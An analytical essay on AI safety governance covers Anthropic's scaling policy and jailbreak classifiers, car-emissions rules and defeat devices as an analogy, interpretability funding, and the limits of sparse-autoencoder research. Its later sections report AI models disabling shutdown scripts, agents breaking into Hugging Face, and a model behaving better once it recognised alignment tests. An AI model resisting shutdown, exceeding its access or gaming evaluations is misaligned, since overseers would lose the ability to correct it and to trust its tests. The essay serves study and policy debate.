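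Karnofsky gives at least as much weight to the work that followed the research. Engineers had to build the classifiers into Anthropic's products and rebuild them as the products changed. Customers complained about false alarms, and someone had to decide which ones to exempt. Companies that sell access to Claude on their own platforms had to run the same protections. This work fell to people in different departments, who had other priorities and their own views about what was dangerous. Because the company had declared the goal publicly, the Responsible Scaling Officer could keep asking all of them about it. He thinks that otherwise only some of them would have made it a priority, and the result would have been weak because robustness requires many things to go right at once.

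This mechanism is milder than the one in the worked example, where a closed gate cost the developer $0.5bn a month. Karnofsky thinks the pressure came mostly from everyone knowing that leadership had publicly committed to the goal, so anyone who endangered it met resistance. Even the published safeguards report created such pressure. When someone proposed loosening the classifiers, colleagues would point out that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

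There is reason to discount his testimony somewhat. He helped METR develop the idea of RSPs in 2023, so he has an interest in their having worked. He also led the rewrite that replaced required halts with published goals, so he has an interest in the view that the goals produced most of the safety work. Anthropic reached the same conclusion in February 2026, adding that it had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place at reasonable cost, but it was assessing itself. We also can't know what would have happened from 2023 to 2025 without the RSP. Concerned staff and the fear of a disaster might have led the company to build some version of the classifiers anyway.

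Evidence from outside the company is consistent with his account but doesn't confirm it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of government tests of more than 30 advanced systems. The testers found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards they attacked, but the expert time needed to find them for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* quotes the institute's explanation that such differences usually depend on how much effort and money a company has put into its defences. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that progress was uneven and most notable in biological misuse.

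So robustness seems to improve where companies decide to put resources into it. But the institute did not name the two models, and its tests could not show why a company made that decision. Other developers are not a clean control group either, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's within months, and some companies have since built classifiers against biological weapons too.

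Karnofsky is probably right that the RSP led to the jailbreak work. Classifiers cost money and sometimes turn away paying customers, while most of the people they protect will never use the product, so a company usually needs another reason to spend money on them. Anthropic's researchers published their first results in January 2025, four months before the company activated ASL-3, which partly answers the worry that developers will start research only once a gate has shut. Karnofsky is less sure that the work was worth all the energy it took.

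The judging was weaker than the engineering, because Anthropic wrote the standard, interpreted it and decided that it had met it. In the safeguards report, Anthropic called its interpretation "largely qualitative". It had to identify the most likely ways AI could help someone obtain a weapon and put significant obstacles in the way. The company openly discussed stricter readings and rejected them as disproportionate. That reasoning is hard to fault, since nobody can yet reliably quantify the risk. But Anthropic published this interpretation in the same document in which it announced that it had met the standard, when Opus 4 was ready for release. Under the strictest reading it considered, which required safeguards that work every time, Anthropic could not have released the model under ASL-3.

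### Security, and a target nobody could reach

The security standard had more mixed results. Anthropic reported more than 100 new controls, and 5.2% of its employees worked on security or closely related jobs, just inside the 5–10% the standard had anticipated. Employees now needed a second person's approval to access the weights. The company also began to limit how fast data could leave the computers that hold the weights. Because the weights are a very large file, a thief would need a long time to copy them out and might get caught.

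Karnofsky thinks the policy was right to make Anthropic hire more security staff, but he is unsure about the rest. The focus on a few measures to protect the weights may have drawn effort away from duller work that would have made the whole company safer. Employees disagreed about what the standard meant. Some thought it required protecting the weights from technically sophisticated colleagues with authorised access, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others assumed a less demanding standard, which he thinks Anthropic would probably have met without the data limits. Anthropic settled the wording in the month of the launch by excluding sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard covered.

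The next level, ASL-4, led to no comparable burst of work. The RSP said little about it, but people at Anthropic generally took it to mean protecting the weights, and perhaps the classifiers, against state-backed attackers. Leadership thought there was a reasonable chance models would reach the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready by then without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be the same. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, a research institute, that describes the highest of its security levels for model weights as "currently not possible".

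Karnofsky writes that work on ASL-4 lacked the urgency of ASL-3. Staff could try long shots that would probably waste money, or improve security gradually and hope that the requirement would not apply soon. He also felt pressure to judge that models had not reached the threshold.

One change to the worked example can reproduce this result. In the original, $1bn of research halved a 24-month wait at the gate. Suppose the problem is so hard that the same money cuts the wait only to 23 months. The research route then costs $1bn + 23 × $0.5bn = $12.5bn, while doing nothing costs $12bn. A developer that cares only about money would drop the research, however firm the gate, and its best remaining options would be to weaken the rule or argue that it doesn't apply.

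Karnofsky concludes that a forcing function (a public requirement that makes an organisation do work it would otherwise postpone) works best when the target is ambitious but achievable. The targets in the old RSP were based on what would make the risk low, and nobody had checked whether a company could meet them. Robustness to jailbreaks proved achievable, but security against states did not. He adds that the goal has to be worth reaching even if circumstances change. For example, very strong protection on a few topics might be worth less than moderate protection on many.

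The conclusion about which targets motivate people is plausible, but an achievable target may still leave the public at considerable risk. Anthropic recognised this when it said it could have made the higher levels easy to comply with, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. The problem is worse for interpretability. Showing that a very capable model has no dangerous goals currently looks more like an ASL-4 requirement than an ASL-3 one, and a test that developers could pass within a year using today's tools would probably show much less than a gate is meant to show.

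### The 90% cut in car exhaust

American carmakers in the 1960s had little reason to spend money on cleaner exhaust, because the buyer of a cleaner car would pay for the equipment while everyone else got most of the benefit. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest manufacturers of conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and they settled the case.

Congress then set targets that no car in mass production could meet. The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1970 required cars of the 1975 model year to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel than the 1970 limits allowed. For nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, 1976 cars had to emit 90% less than 1971 cars actually did. The law worked as a gate because a company needed a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before it could sell a model, and could be fined up to $10,000 for each car sold without one. The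 EPA could postpone each deadline by one year, but only if, among other conditions, a manufacturer had made every effort in good faith and the technology was still not available.

The deadlines slipped repeatedly. William Ruckelshaus, who ran the EPA, refused a postponement in 1972. In *International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), a federal appeals court sent the decision back to him, partly because the economy could suffer if a big manufacturer could not sell its 1975 cars. He then allowed an extra year and set interim limits, with stricter ones for California. Congress granted more time in 1974, after the oil crisis, and again in 1977, when it weakened the final limit for nitrogen oxides from 0.4 to 1 gram per mile. The original limit for unburnt fuel took effect in 1980 and the one for carbon monoxide in 1981.

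The technology arrived much sooner than that. Most new American cars of the 1975 model year had a catalytic converter, which passes exhaust over metals such as platinum that help turn carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel into carbon dioxide and water. The basic idea was decades old, but the industry had lacked a converter that it could mass-produce and that would last for years on the road. It had also lacked a supply of unleaded petrol, which converters need because lead ruins the catalyst. The EPA made large filling stations sell unleaded petrol from 1974. Honda, then a small competitor, met the original 1975 limits with a redesigned engine and no converter, which made it harder for larger companies to insist that the limits were impossible to meet. By the early 1980s, most new cars had converters that also reduced nitrogen oxides. The EPA now estimates that new cars are about 99% cleaner than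 1970 models for common pollutants.

This complicates Karnofsky's conclusion, because the 1970 target could not be met on time but still produced a great deal of work. Two differences from ASL-4 probably explain why. All the manufacturers faced the same law, so none fell behind by complying. And when the deadline proved impossible, officials and Congress postponed it a year or two at a time and set an interim limit that still required companies to improve. Nobody outside Anthropic could adjust its commitment this way.

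### Cars built to recognise the test

In the EPA's standard emissions test, a car on laboratory rollers follows a published schedule of speeds. Manufacturers run most of these tests themselves. A manufacturer can pass by making a car pollute less on the rollers than on the road, and the law calls a part or program that does this a defeat device.

Since the 1970s, American regulators have accused manufacturers of building engines that pollute less in emissions tests than on the road. In 1974 Volkswagen paid $120,000 to settle an EPA complaint about temperature-sensing switches that affected the emission controls on some of its 1973 models. In 1995 General Motors settled for about $45m over some 470,000 Cadillacs whose engines burned more fuel and emitted far more carbon monoxide when the air conditioning was on, because the test was run with it off. In 1998 seven makers of heavy diesel engines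 settled for about $1bn after the government accused them of programming engines to cut nitrogen oxides during the test and let them rise on the motorway.

Volkswagen's later fraud was much larger. From the 2009 model year, it sold more than half a million diesel cars in the United States with software that detected emissions tests from signs such as the steering wheel's position. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. In its 2017 guilty plea, Volkswagen admitted that the people responsible had realised they could not design a diesel that both met the stricter American limits and attracted enough customers.

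The same law thus led to both invention and cheating, and one company could do both. Invention was more likely when a rival had shown that the target was possible and when honest compliance left the manufacturer with a car it could still sell. Cheating tended to occur when the test was predictable and differed from normal driving, when the manufacturer ran the test itself, and when the limit conflicted with the product's main attraction. The early penalties were also tiny compared with the cost of redesigning an engine. All of these conditions could apply to an AI developer that runs its own interpretability tests when it has a finished model waiting for release.

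Volkswagen was eventually caught through emissions tests on ordinary roads. In 2013, West Virginia University researchers working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, drove three diesel cars fitted with portable instruments. The two Volkswagens emitted many times the legal limit, while the BMW mostly stayed within it. Volkswagen spent more than a year blaming technical problems and unusual driving conditions. It confessed in September 2015, after regulators refused to certify its 2016 diesels without an explanation.

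The researchers could test the cars without Volkswagen's cooperation or its opinion about what counts as clean, because nitrogen oxide is the same substance on a road as in a laboratory, and anyone with the right instrument can measure how much a car emits. Outsiders can test misuse safeguards in a similar way, by attacking a model and seeing whether it gives a dangerous answer, though people argue about how much detail makes an answer dangerous. But no agreed measure of understanding exists, and an outsider who repeated Larch's blind test would learn only how good Larch's tools are.

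## Who funds interpretability without a gate, and would more money be enough?

We can credit a gate only with research that nobody would have done without it. Carmakers in the 1960s had so little reason to clean up their exhaust that most of what they did after 1970 probably would not have happened without regulation. AI companies and investors already fund interpretability for their own reasons, so a gate would have to add to that research.

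### What companies and investors already pay for

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, Amodei set Anthropic a target that interpretability should "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He wanted a check-up, like an MRI scan, that would probably reveal whether a model tends to deceive people or seek power, and where its defences against jailbreaks are weak. He expected such scans to become a key part of how Anthropic tested its most capable models, such as those at ASL-4. That would have come close to an interpretability gate, but Anthropic's July 2026 policy does not require a model to pass a scan.

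The target is hard to check. "Most" means a share of all a model's problems, and nobody has a complete list of those. Anthropic could report what share of deliberately planted problems its tools find, but that figure would have the same weakness as Larch's blind test. Even in late 2026, close to the deadline, outsiders have no clear way to tell whether the company is on track.

Amodei also had a commercial reason for the work. Lenders that are legally required to explain their mortgage decisions, for example, can't use a model that nobody can explain. He wrote that Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into an advantage in industries like lending, and told competitors who disliked the idea to invest in it themselves.

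Investors have found the commercial case for interpretability convincing. Goodfire, a startup that sells interpretability tools, raised $50m in April 2025, less than a year after its founding. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, led the round, and Anthropic took part. In SVDaily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025), Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls mechanistic interpretability "among the best bets" for making models understandable. But Anthropic invested only $1m, its first direct investment in another startup, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作* (2026). In February 2026, Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* announced another $150m, at a valuation of $1.25bn. Goodfire has now raised $209m in total, according to a Bloomberg report that Ben's Bites relayed.

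The biggest offer came from OpenAI after a series of accidents in the summer of 2026, when its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and caused other security breaches. The Information reported in *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders spoke several times with Goodfire while staff tried to work out why the accidents had happened. One executive suggested buying the startup for more than $5bn. IT之家 adds that Goodfire's managers thought it might be worth more if it stayed independent and had several developers as customers, and the companies made no deal.

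In November they agreed on a smaller arrangement, in which Goodfire's researchers will work inside OpenAI, analysing models during training to find faults and unexpected behaviour. They will publish some findings, but the findings' "primary audience" is OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

So a developer will consider paying a great deal for interpretability even without a gate, at least after its models have done something embarrassing that it can't explain. But the $5bn is a poor guide to research spending, because most of it would have gone to Goodfire's shareholders. The price might still have encouraged research by showing investors what an interpretability company could be worth.

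Customers also influence what researchers study. Goodfire advertises tools for controlling a model's behaviour and improving its performance, and the Arc Institute, a biology research organisation, has used them to extract biological concepts from a model trained on DNA. A biology lab has little reason to pay for research into whether a model has a hidden goal. A gate would add the most by leading to funding for research that customers don't need.

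Interpretability research is still a small enough field for one company's decision to matter. Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, says it grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which helped to audit Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, had five people in late 2025. Larch moved eight times as many engineers, forty in all, in March.

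Public money could pay for some of the work that has no customer. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* proposed grants and prizes from US agencies, including the National Science Foundation and the military research agency DARPA. It also recommended that the government prefer interpretable systems when buying AI for high-stakes uses. That would be a milder incentive than a gate, because a developer that couldn't explain its model could lose a contract but still scale. But officials would have to rank models by how well people understand them, which the memo concedes is currently difficult. Regulators enforcing a gate would have the same problem.

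### OpenAI's promise of 20%

Companies can also promise resources for safety research without promising to stop scaling if they fail to deliver. In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) pledged "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years" to controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Interpretability was only one part of the plan, but the pledge shows how a company can break a public promise when it faces so few consequences for doing so.

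The team at the centre of the effort, called Superalignment, lasted less than a year. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) draws on interviews with about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all said that it never received close to 20%. Executives routinely refused its requests for extra computing power. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote after resigning in May 2024 that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI then disbanded the team, which had about 25 people left, and did not respond to Kahn's questions. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later reported that the team had received around 1–2% of OpenAI's computing power, on the oldest hardware.

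OpenAI's pledge could be read in several ways. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or 1–2% for three years with the bulk in the fourth. OpenAI had also promised the compute to the problem rather than to this team alone, and said it expected other teams to contribute. But if the New Yorker measured its 1–2% against the same total, the team's share was too low even for the 5% reading. It would fit only the third reading, and OpenAI closed the team two years before the fourth year would have begun.

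Karnofsky thinks a public commitment got Anthropic's ASL-3 classifiers built, but OpenAI's public commitment to its Superalignment team did little. Anthropic had tied its commitment to a release and had a Responsible Scaling Officer to keep asking about it, whereas OpenAI could release models while the Superalignment team waited for chips. Kahn's sources said that Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough influence to get it compute, and that he played no part in directing it after his failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. One source said the shortage had started well before then, which suggests that losing Sutskever was not the only cause.

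OpenAI made another promise of this kind in September 2026, when Altman said that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to its internal systems. The programme it announced in November, which includes Goodfire's work, is narrower. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four outside organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that it expects to deepen these arrangements and that no standards for them exist yet.

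In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the programme because nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything, but wrote that it did not meet Altman's commitment. ITPro saw more political pressure behind the programme, because OpenAI had linked it to a White House accord the company signed in September. The accord is voluntary, so the two accounts are compatible. Outsiders could at least compare Altman's commitment with the result within days, which they could never do with a promised share of OpenAI's compute.

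### Whether money buys understanding

Amodei wrote that he would bet strongly on a reliable "MRI for AI" within 5 to 10 years, or between 2030 and 2035. He thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027, and he called it basically unacceptable to be totally ignorant of how such systems work. A gate could narrow the gap between the arrival of these systems and reliable interpretability by delaying the models or speeding up the research.

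In a footnote, Amodei doubted that any slowdown was possible, even among companies in democratic countries, given how much money AI could make. He thought truly compelling evidence of danger would make one "just barely possible", and that interpretability was the most likely way to find such evidence. He therefore thought a halt might require interpretability first, whereas Hubinger expected a halt to produce it.

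He also thought it was too early to make companies run such scans, because it was "not even clear what a prospective law should ask companies to do". He preferred a law requiring them to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before a release. A chief executive has an obvious interest in avoiding a mandate, but Hubinger had given much the same reason for leaving his own test unspecified.

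Whether money can speed up the research depends on what is holding it back, and Amodei's account of the field's history gives evidence on both sides. Most of the small units in a language model, called neurons, respond to many unrelated concepts, because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons. This is called superposition, and it blocked researchers for a while. They got past it with the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features, some of which people can name. The technique already existed in signal processing, so researchers had mostly lacked the idea of applying it to language models.

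Resources mattered more for the next step. Anthropic used the technique to find over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and had another AI system label them. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, which would make 30 million about 3% of the total. Larger SAEs pick up concepts that smaller ones miss, so a team with more money could probably find more. But Amodei asks what anyone would do with a complete list, and admits there is "still a gap from abstract theory to practical value".

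Google DeepMind's interpretability team approached that gap differently. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda (2025), who leads the team, announced that it had given up trying to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. It now picks specific safety problems and measures its progress on test tasks. A shortage of money doesn't explain the change very well, since the team has access to Google's best models and a lot of compute, and says it is largely free to choose its own work. The team wrote that near-complete reverse-engineering still felt "far out of reach", though it couldn't rule out that ambitious goals would work "with time and investment".

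The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs. Much of that effort went into making them reproduce a model's internal activity more accurately, but the researchers later found it unclear what a lower error meant. They came to think that SAEs were useful for discovering unexpected things inside a model, but not useful enough to justify how much the field had invested in them. Other laboratories could reasonably disagree, but this is a fairly direct case of spending that improved a metric much faster than it improved understanding.

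In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda said he saw no realistic way for researchers to understand a model well enough to give the "robust guarantees" of safety that some people want. A strict gate would have to require something close to those guarantees.

Researchers at other organisations also see many unsolved problems. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) has more than twenty authors, from Anthropic, Apollo Research and several universities as well as Google DeepMind. Nanda's team describes a difficulty that is particularly awkward for a gate. The team suspects that a model's behaviour comes from some clear structure, which explains its main features, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb. Researchers have made progress on the clear structure but little on the rest. Understanding the clear structure may be enough to diagnose a fault someone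 has already noticed, but to show that a model has no dangerous goal, a developer would also need evidence about the parts nobody can read.

A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected to the team's way of choosing research, arguing that people rarely know in advance what a breakthrough will be good for. The commenter asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin working only on plans that would prove useful within ten years. The team conceded that this might be right and that its members disagree about it. If the commenter is right, a company with a finished model held up by a gate is a poor sponsor for the most important research.

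Automation could change this by letting companies spend money to generate ideas. In 2023, OpenAI planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and run it on vast amounts of compute. Anthropic was already using AI to label features, and Amodei wanted to automate the search for circuits, the groups of features that carry out the steps of a computation. But AI can also speed up the development of new models, so interpretability would not necessarily catch up. Someone would also have to check the automated researcher. OpenAI intended to do this partly by searching the researcher's internals for problems, so it would already have needed some of the understanding that the researcher was supposed to provide.

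Money clearly matters. One of Kahn's sources said that the lack of compute held back the Superalignment team's more ambitious ideas. More funding would probably produce better tools sooner, but there is much less reason to expect it to produce the kind of understanding that Hubinger wanted a gate to require, at least on a company's schedule.

In the worked example, suppose the developer still loses $0.5bn for each month at a closed gate, but understanding will take five years however much it spends. Waiting honestly then costs 60 × $0.5bn = $30bn, and paying for research saves nothing. The package of selected demonstrations still costs $0.05bn. If it has a 30% chance of satisfying the judge, deterring the developer from trying it takes a penalty of about $12.8bn, compared with $2.9bn when research could open the gate at a total cost of $7bn. A firm gate with a good judge would still keep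 a dangerous model off the market for five years, which Aguirre would probably consider a success, but the benefit would come mostly from the delay and not from the promised research.

### Relabelled work and diverted effort

A gate might also add less research than it appears to. Nanda's team now includes a wide range of work in its scope, from reading a model's written reasoning to using its internal activity for monitoring, and says it doesn't much care whether anyone calls this mechanistic interpretability. That attitude is sensible for researchers, but if a rule required a developer to spend a certain amount on interpretability, such a broad scope would let the developer meet much of the requirement by renaming work it already does. A gate that requires a result is harder to satisfy this way, provided that the result depends on understanding the model.

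It could also pull researchers away from more useful work. Nanda's team investigated why Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. The researchers began with the cheapest method, which was to read the model's written reasoning, and found that it seemed confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown mattered more. When they changed the instructions to say that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. If a gate had required an explanation from the model's internals, the team would have had to do a much more expensive study of a question it had already largely answered. (Another group found that some of OpenAI's coding models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instructions, so the explanation may not apply to every model.)

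But the cheap methods sometimes fail. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of bad behaviour fell to 0%, partly because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Lindsey's team weakened the internal pattern associated with that recognition, and the rate rose to about 8%. Looking inside the model revealed bad behaviour that the ordinary tests had missed, which is the kind of case Hubinger was worried about. The method was fairly simple, and SAEs did no better despite all the work that had gone into them. A gate that specified a particular technique could easily have directed funding to the wrong one.

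Nanda's team thinks researchers need test tasks to avoid fooling themselves, but it sees the same danger in them that Larch's engineers faced in their blind test. For example, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions could get a perfect score and still miss a model that deceives strategically. The team advises changing the task when it stops tracking the real goal. A researcher can do that in an afternoon, but a company that changed its test while a model was waiting to pass it would seem to be weakening its own rule.

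Amodei compares interpretability to a hidden exam, which is useful because training hasn't taught the model how to pass it. To keep it useful, he warns developers against training a model directly on what interpretability tools find, and against using the results too often to adjust training. Larch would be tempted to do both. If its search of the real model found a hidden goal, it could retrain the model and search again until nothing showed. By then it might have removed the goal, or only taught the model to hide it from those tools. Larch could save one tool for a single final search, but if the model failed that too, Larch would have to stop or use up its last independent check.

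## How have companies described their interpretability results?

Amodei's figure of more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet comes from a May 2024 Anthropic paper whose findings are probably the best known in interpretability. Outsiders have since debated the findings, tried to replicate them and accused Anthropic of overselling them. No release depended on them, so Anthropic had less reason to exaggerate than Larch did in March.

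### What Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) tested whether SAEs would work on a model that people use. Eight months earlier, Anthropic had tried them on a one-layer toy model.

The researchers recorded the numbers that Claude computes for each word fragment, halfway through the model. Call this list *x*. An SAE tries to rebuild *x* by adding together a few patterns from a large stock:

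rebuilt *x* = *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

Each *d* is a fixed pattern that stands for one feature, each *f* is the strength of that feature at the moment (zero or more), and *b* is a constant. Training adjusts the patterns to make this sum as small as possible, on average, over a large amount of text:

(distance between *x* and rebuilt *x*)² + λ × (total strength of all features)

The number λ sets the penalty for using features, so the SAE learns to leave most of them at zero. Researchers hope each feature will then stand for a single idea. But the sum doesn't reward features for making sense to people, so researchers have to check that afterwards. Templeton and colleagues wrote that they had no gold-standard way to judge an SAE's quality and used the sum as a rough guide.

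Their largest SAE had about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 were active at a time, and the rebuilt lists captured at least 65% of the variation in the originals. About 65% of the features were "dead", meaning they never became active in a sample of ten million word fragments. That leaves about 12 million working features, so Amodei's figure seems to include the dead ones. Some of those may respond to very rare things. But if even a small model contains a billion concepts, as Amodei thinks, the working features would cover about 1% of them, not 3%.

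One feature responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and more weakly to other bridges and monuments. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the SAE had trained only on text. To test descriptions like this one, the researchers had another model, Claude 3 Opus, read about 1,000 passages that activated the feature and rate how well each fitted the description. The passages that activated the feature most strongly fitted well. The researchers also turned features up by hand, which they call steering. When they set a "transit infrastructure" feature to five times its normal maximum and asked for the best way to get to a nearby grocery store, Claude's answer changed from "Walk" to "Walk across the bridge".

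Other features responded to lying, power-seeking and biological weapons. Templeton and colleagues warned readers not to read too much into these, because knowing about lies is different from being able to lie, and both are different from actually lying. They also disclosed that they had picked their first four examples for being easy to interpret. In the abstract of a version posted in May 2026, they admitted that "we lack rigorous methods for evaluating whether our features faithfully capture model computations". The original web page, which had no abstract, opened with the achievements and the warning about lies, and most of the limitations came later.

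The rating test checks that the concept is present when the feature is active, but a safety check at a gate needs to show that the feature is active when the concept is present. If a deception feature is inactive while a model answers questions, that is reassuring only if the feature is almost always active when the model is deceiving someone. The researchers also found that rarer concepts need larger SAEs to pick them up, so a goal that a model almost never acts on could be one of the hardest things to find.

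### Casper's ten predictions

Sixteen days before Anthropic's paper came out, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper published ten predictions about what it would achieve. On the day of its release, he judged in *EIS XIII* (scasper, 2024) that the paper had met only the first three.

Anthropic achieved three of the ten accomplishments that Stephen Casper listed for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). One was looking at what activated the features and seeing whether it seemed coherent, which Casper had given a 99% chance of happening, according to Manifold's *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*. Another was a proof of concept for some useful type of task. The seven that Anthropic missed included finding and removing a harmful behaviour at least as well as existing methods can.

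The paper met three of Casper's ten predictions, only slightly fewer than he had expected. He gave it 1 − *p* points for each prediction it met and −*p* for each it missed, where *p* was the probability he had assigned. With three met, the total is 3 minus the sum of all ten probabilities. He reported a score of −0.74, so the probabilities must have added up to 3.74, which is the number of successes he expected on average.

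Casper praised the experiments as "brilliant". His larger objection was that they consisted of illustrations and hand-picked demonstrations, which did not show that SAEs were better than other tools at finding or fixing faults. He also objected to sentences such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models". The evidence supports a modest reading, that some features in one large model are interpretable, but readers will probably remember a stronger claim.

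He also complained that Anthropic did not submit the work to peer review, that its staff promoted every new result in similar words, and that the company seemed to have arranged a *New York Times* article for the day of release. He was starting to wonder whether safety-washing "to score points in social media, news, and government" explained the team's agenda better than practical safety work did.

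Users of Manifold, a prediction market, bet on whether anyone would achieve at least eight of the ten within about a year, on a model roughly as good as Claude 3 Sonnet. The market resolved to "no", so at least three of the seven had still not been achieved. That supports Casper's view that practical uses were slow to arrive, though it isn't evidence about anyone's motives.

### Whether the accusation was fair

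Several people replied to Casper, and most agreed with part of what he had written. Chris Leong thought it was important to know whether the method worked on large models at all, since people could have expected it to get either better or worse. He added that independent researchers could run many of the experiments Casper wanted, but not this one. These are good reasons to do the research, but they don't address the complaint about how Anthropic presented it.

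Another commenter asked why the steering experiments did not count as a practical task. Casper answered that Anthropic had found its features first and then shown what they could change. He said a fairer test would start with a list of desired changes, try to make them with an SAE, and compare the results with those of other methods. Aaron Scher also criticized the lack of comparisons. He looked through passages that activated a feature for dangerous AI and found that some plainly about the subject activated it only weakly. A monitor that raised an alarm only at high activations would miss them.

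Ryan Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, thought that other people systematically overrated this team's work and that the team could do more to prevent it. This especially worried him in a field that is supposed to detect subtle and dangerous failures. Some of Anthropic's researchers hoped eventually to list all of a model's features and check that none of them indicated deception. Greenblatt expected that this would require much better technology to provide more than "a bit or two of evidence". One bit of evidence doubles or halves the odds, so two bits of evidence against deception would lower a 20% chance that a model was deceptive to about 6%. That reduction is useful, but few people would release a very powerful model because of it.

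Cody Rushing pointed out that Anthropic had been clear that interpretability was far from solved. In the *New York Times* article, Chris Olah, who led the work, mentioned "lots of other challenges ahead", although he also said that the scariest problem no longer looked like a roadblock. Casper accepted these points as basically fair. But he wrote that when the public or a government comes to believe interpretability is solved, we have to ask where they got the idea.

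Some retellings go further than the research. In his blog post *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Willison wrote that Anthropic had extracted "millions of understandable features". The team had studied a few features closely and used AI models to assess a larger sample, so nobody knew whether millions were understandable. *Unveiling the Mind of Claude 3 Sonnet*, a United Nations University blog post, described the findings as "paving the way for more responsible and trustworthy AI technologies". Anthropic let the public talk to Golden Gate Claude, a version with the bridge feature turned up so far that it steered every conversation towards the bridge. It was a memorable and honest demonstration that the feature affected Claude's output, but it didn't show visitors how many other features were missing.

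On this evidence, Casper's suspicion of safety-washing seems too strong, because readers could find the main limitations in the paper. His complaint about the headline claims is better supported, because someone who read only the list of key results would have overestimated the method.

### Coffee, coffins and a test by outsiders

Researchers outside Anthropic can't look inside Claude, so *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) tested the same claims on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download. It used publicly available SAEs, one for each of the model's 32 layers, with about 32,000 features each. An AI model had already labeled each feature based on text that activated it.

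The basic results held up. A feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese, and responded more strongly the more closely a sentence related to it. Llama normally completed "My favorite drink is" with a margarita, but completed it with coffee when the researchers turned up the coffee feature.

Other features behaved less well:

| Label on the feature | What the researchers found |
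|---|---|
| References to coffee | It responded to the letters "coff", including in "coffin". With the feature turned down, a story about a funeral used "casket" instead. |
| The word "Morocco" and related concepts | It also responded to "morsel" and "morals". |
| Drinks, particularly wine and coffee | It responded after "cup of", even in "cup of poison", but not to the word "coffee" alone. |
| Discussions of climate change | It was active on almost 97% of all word fragments. |
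| Mentions of tennis | Turned up a little, it changed Llama's favourite sport from baseball to soccer. Turned up further, it produced tennis. |

The labels also failed to distinguish similar features. One layer had five features about coffee, with labels such as "cafés and coffee culture" and "coffee and its cultural significance". Ronge and colleagues wrote ten phrases for each label. If the labels were accurate, each feature should have responded to its own phrases more strongly than the other four did. Only two of the five did.

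A search for dangerous features would face the same difficulty. Someone might find a feature labelled "deception", see that it stays inactive throughout a test, and never learn that it responds to a few letters or only to deception in novels. Steering could expose some of these mistakes, but Ronge and colleagues found it fragile too. When they steered Llama with a feature about coffee and health, its answer was coffee at one setting and tea at a slightly higher one, and a further small increase began to damage its grammar.

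Ronge and colleagues chose their examples to show what can go wrong, and they say they lacked the resources for a representative sample. Their SAEs were also roughly a thousand times smaller than Anthropic's largest, and someone else had trained them on a different model. So their results can't be used to estimate how often Anthropic's features fail. But they reasonably argue that a few easily found failures are already a concern if people want to rely on the method for safety.

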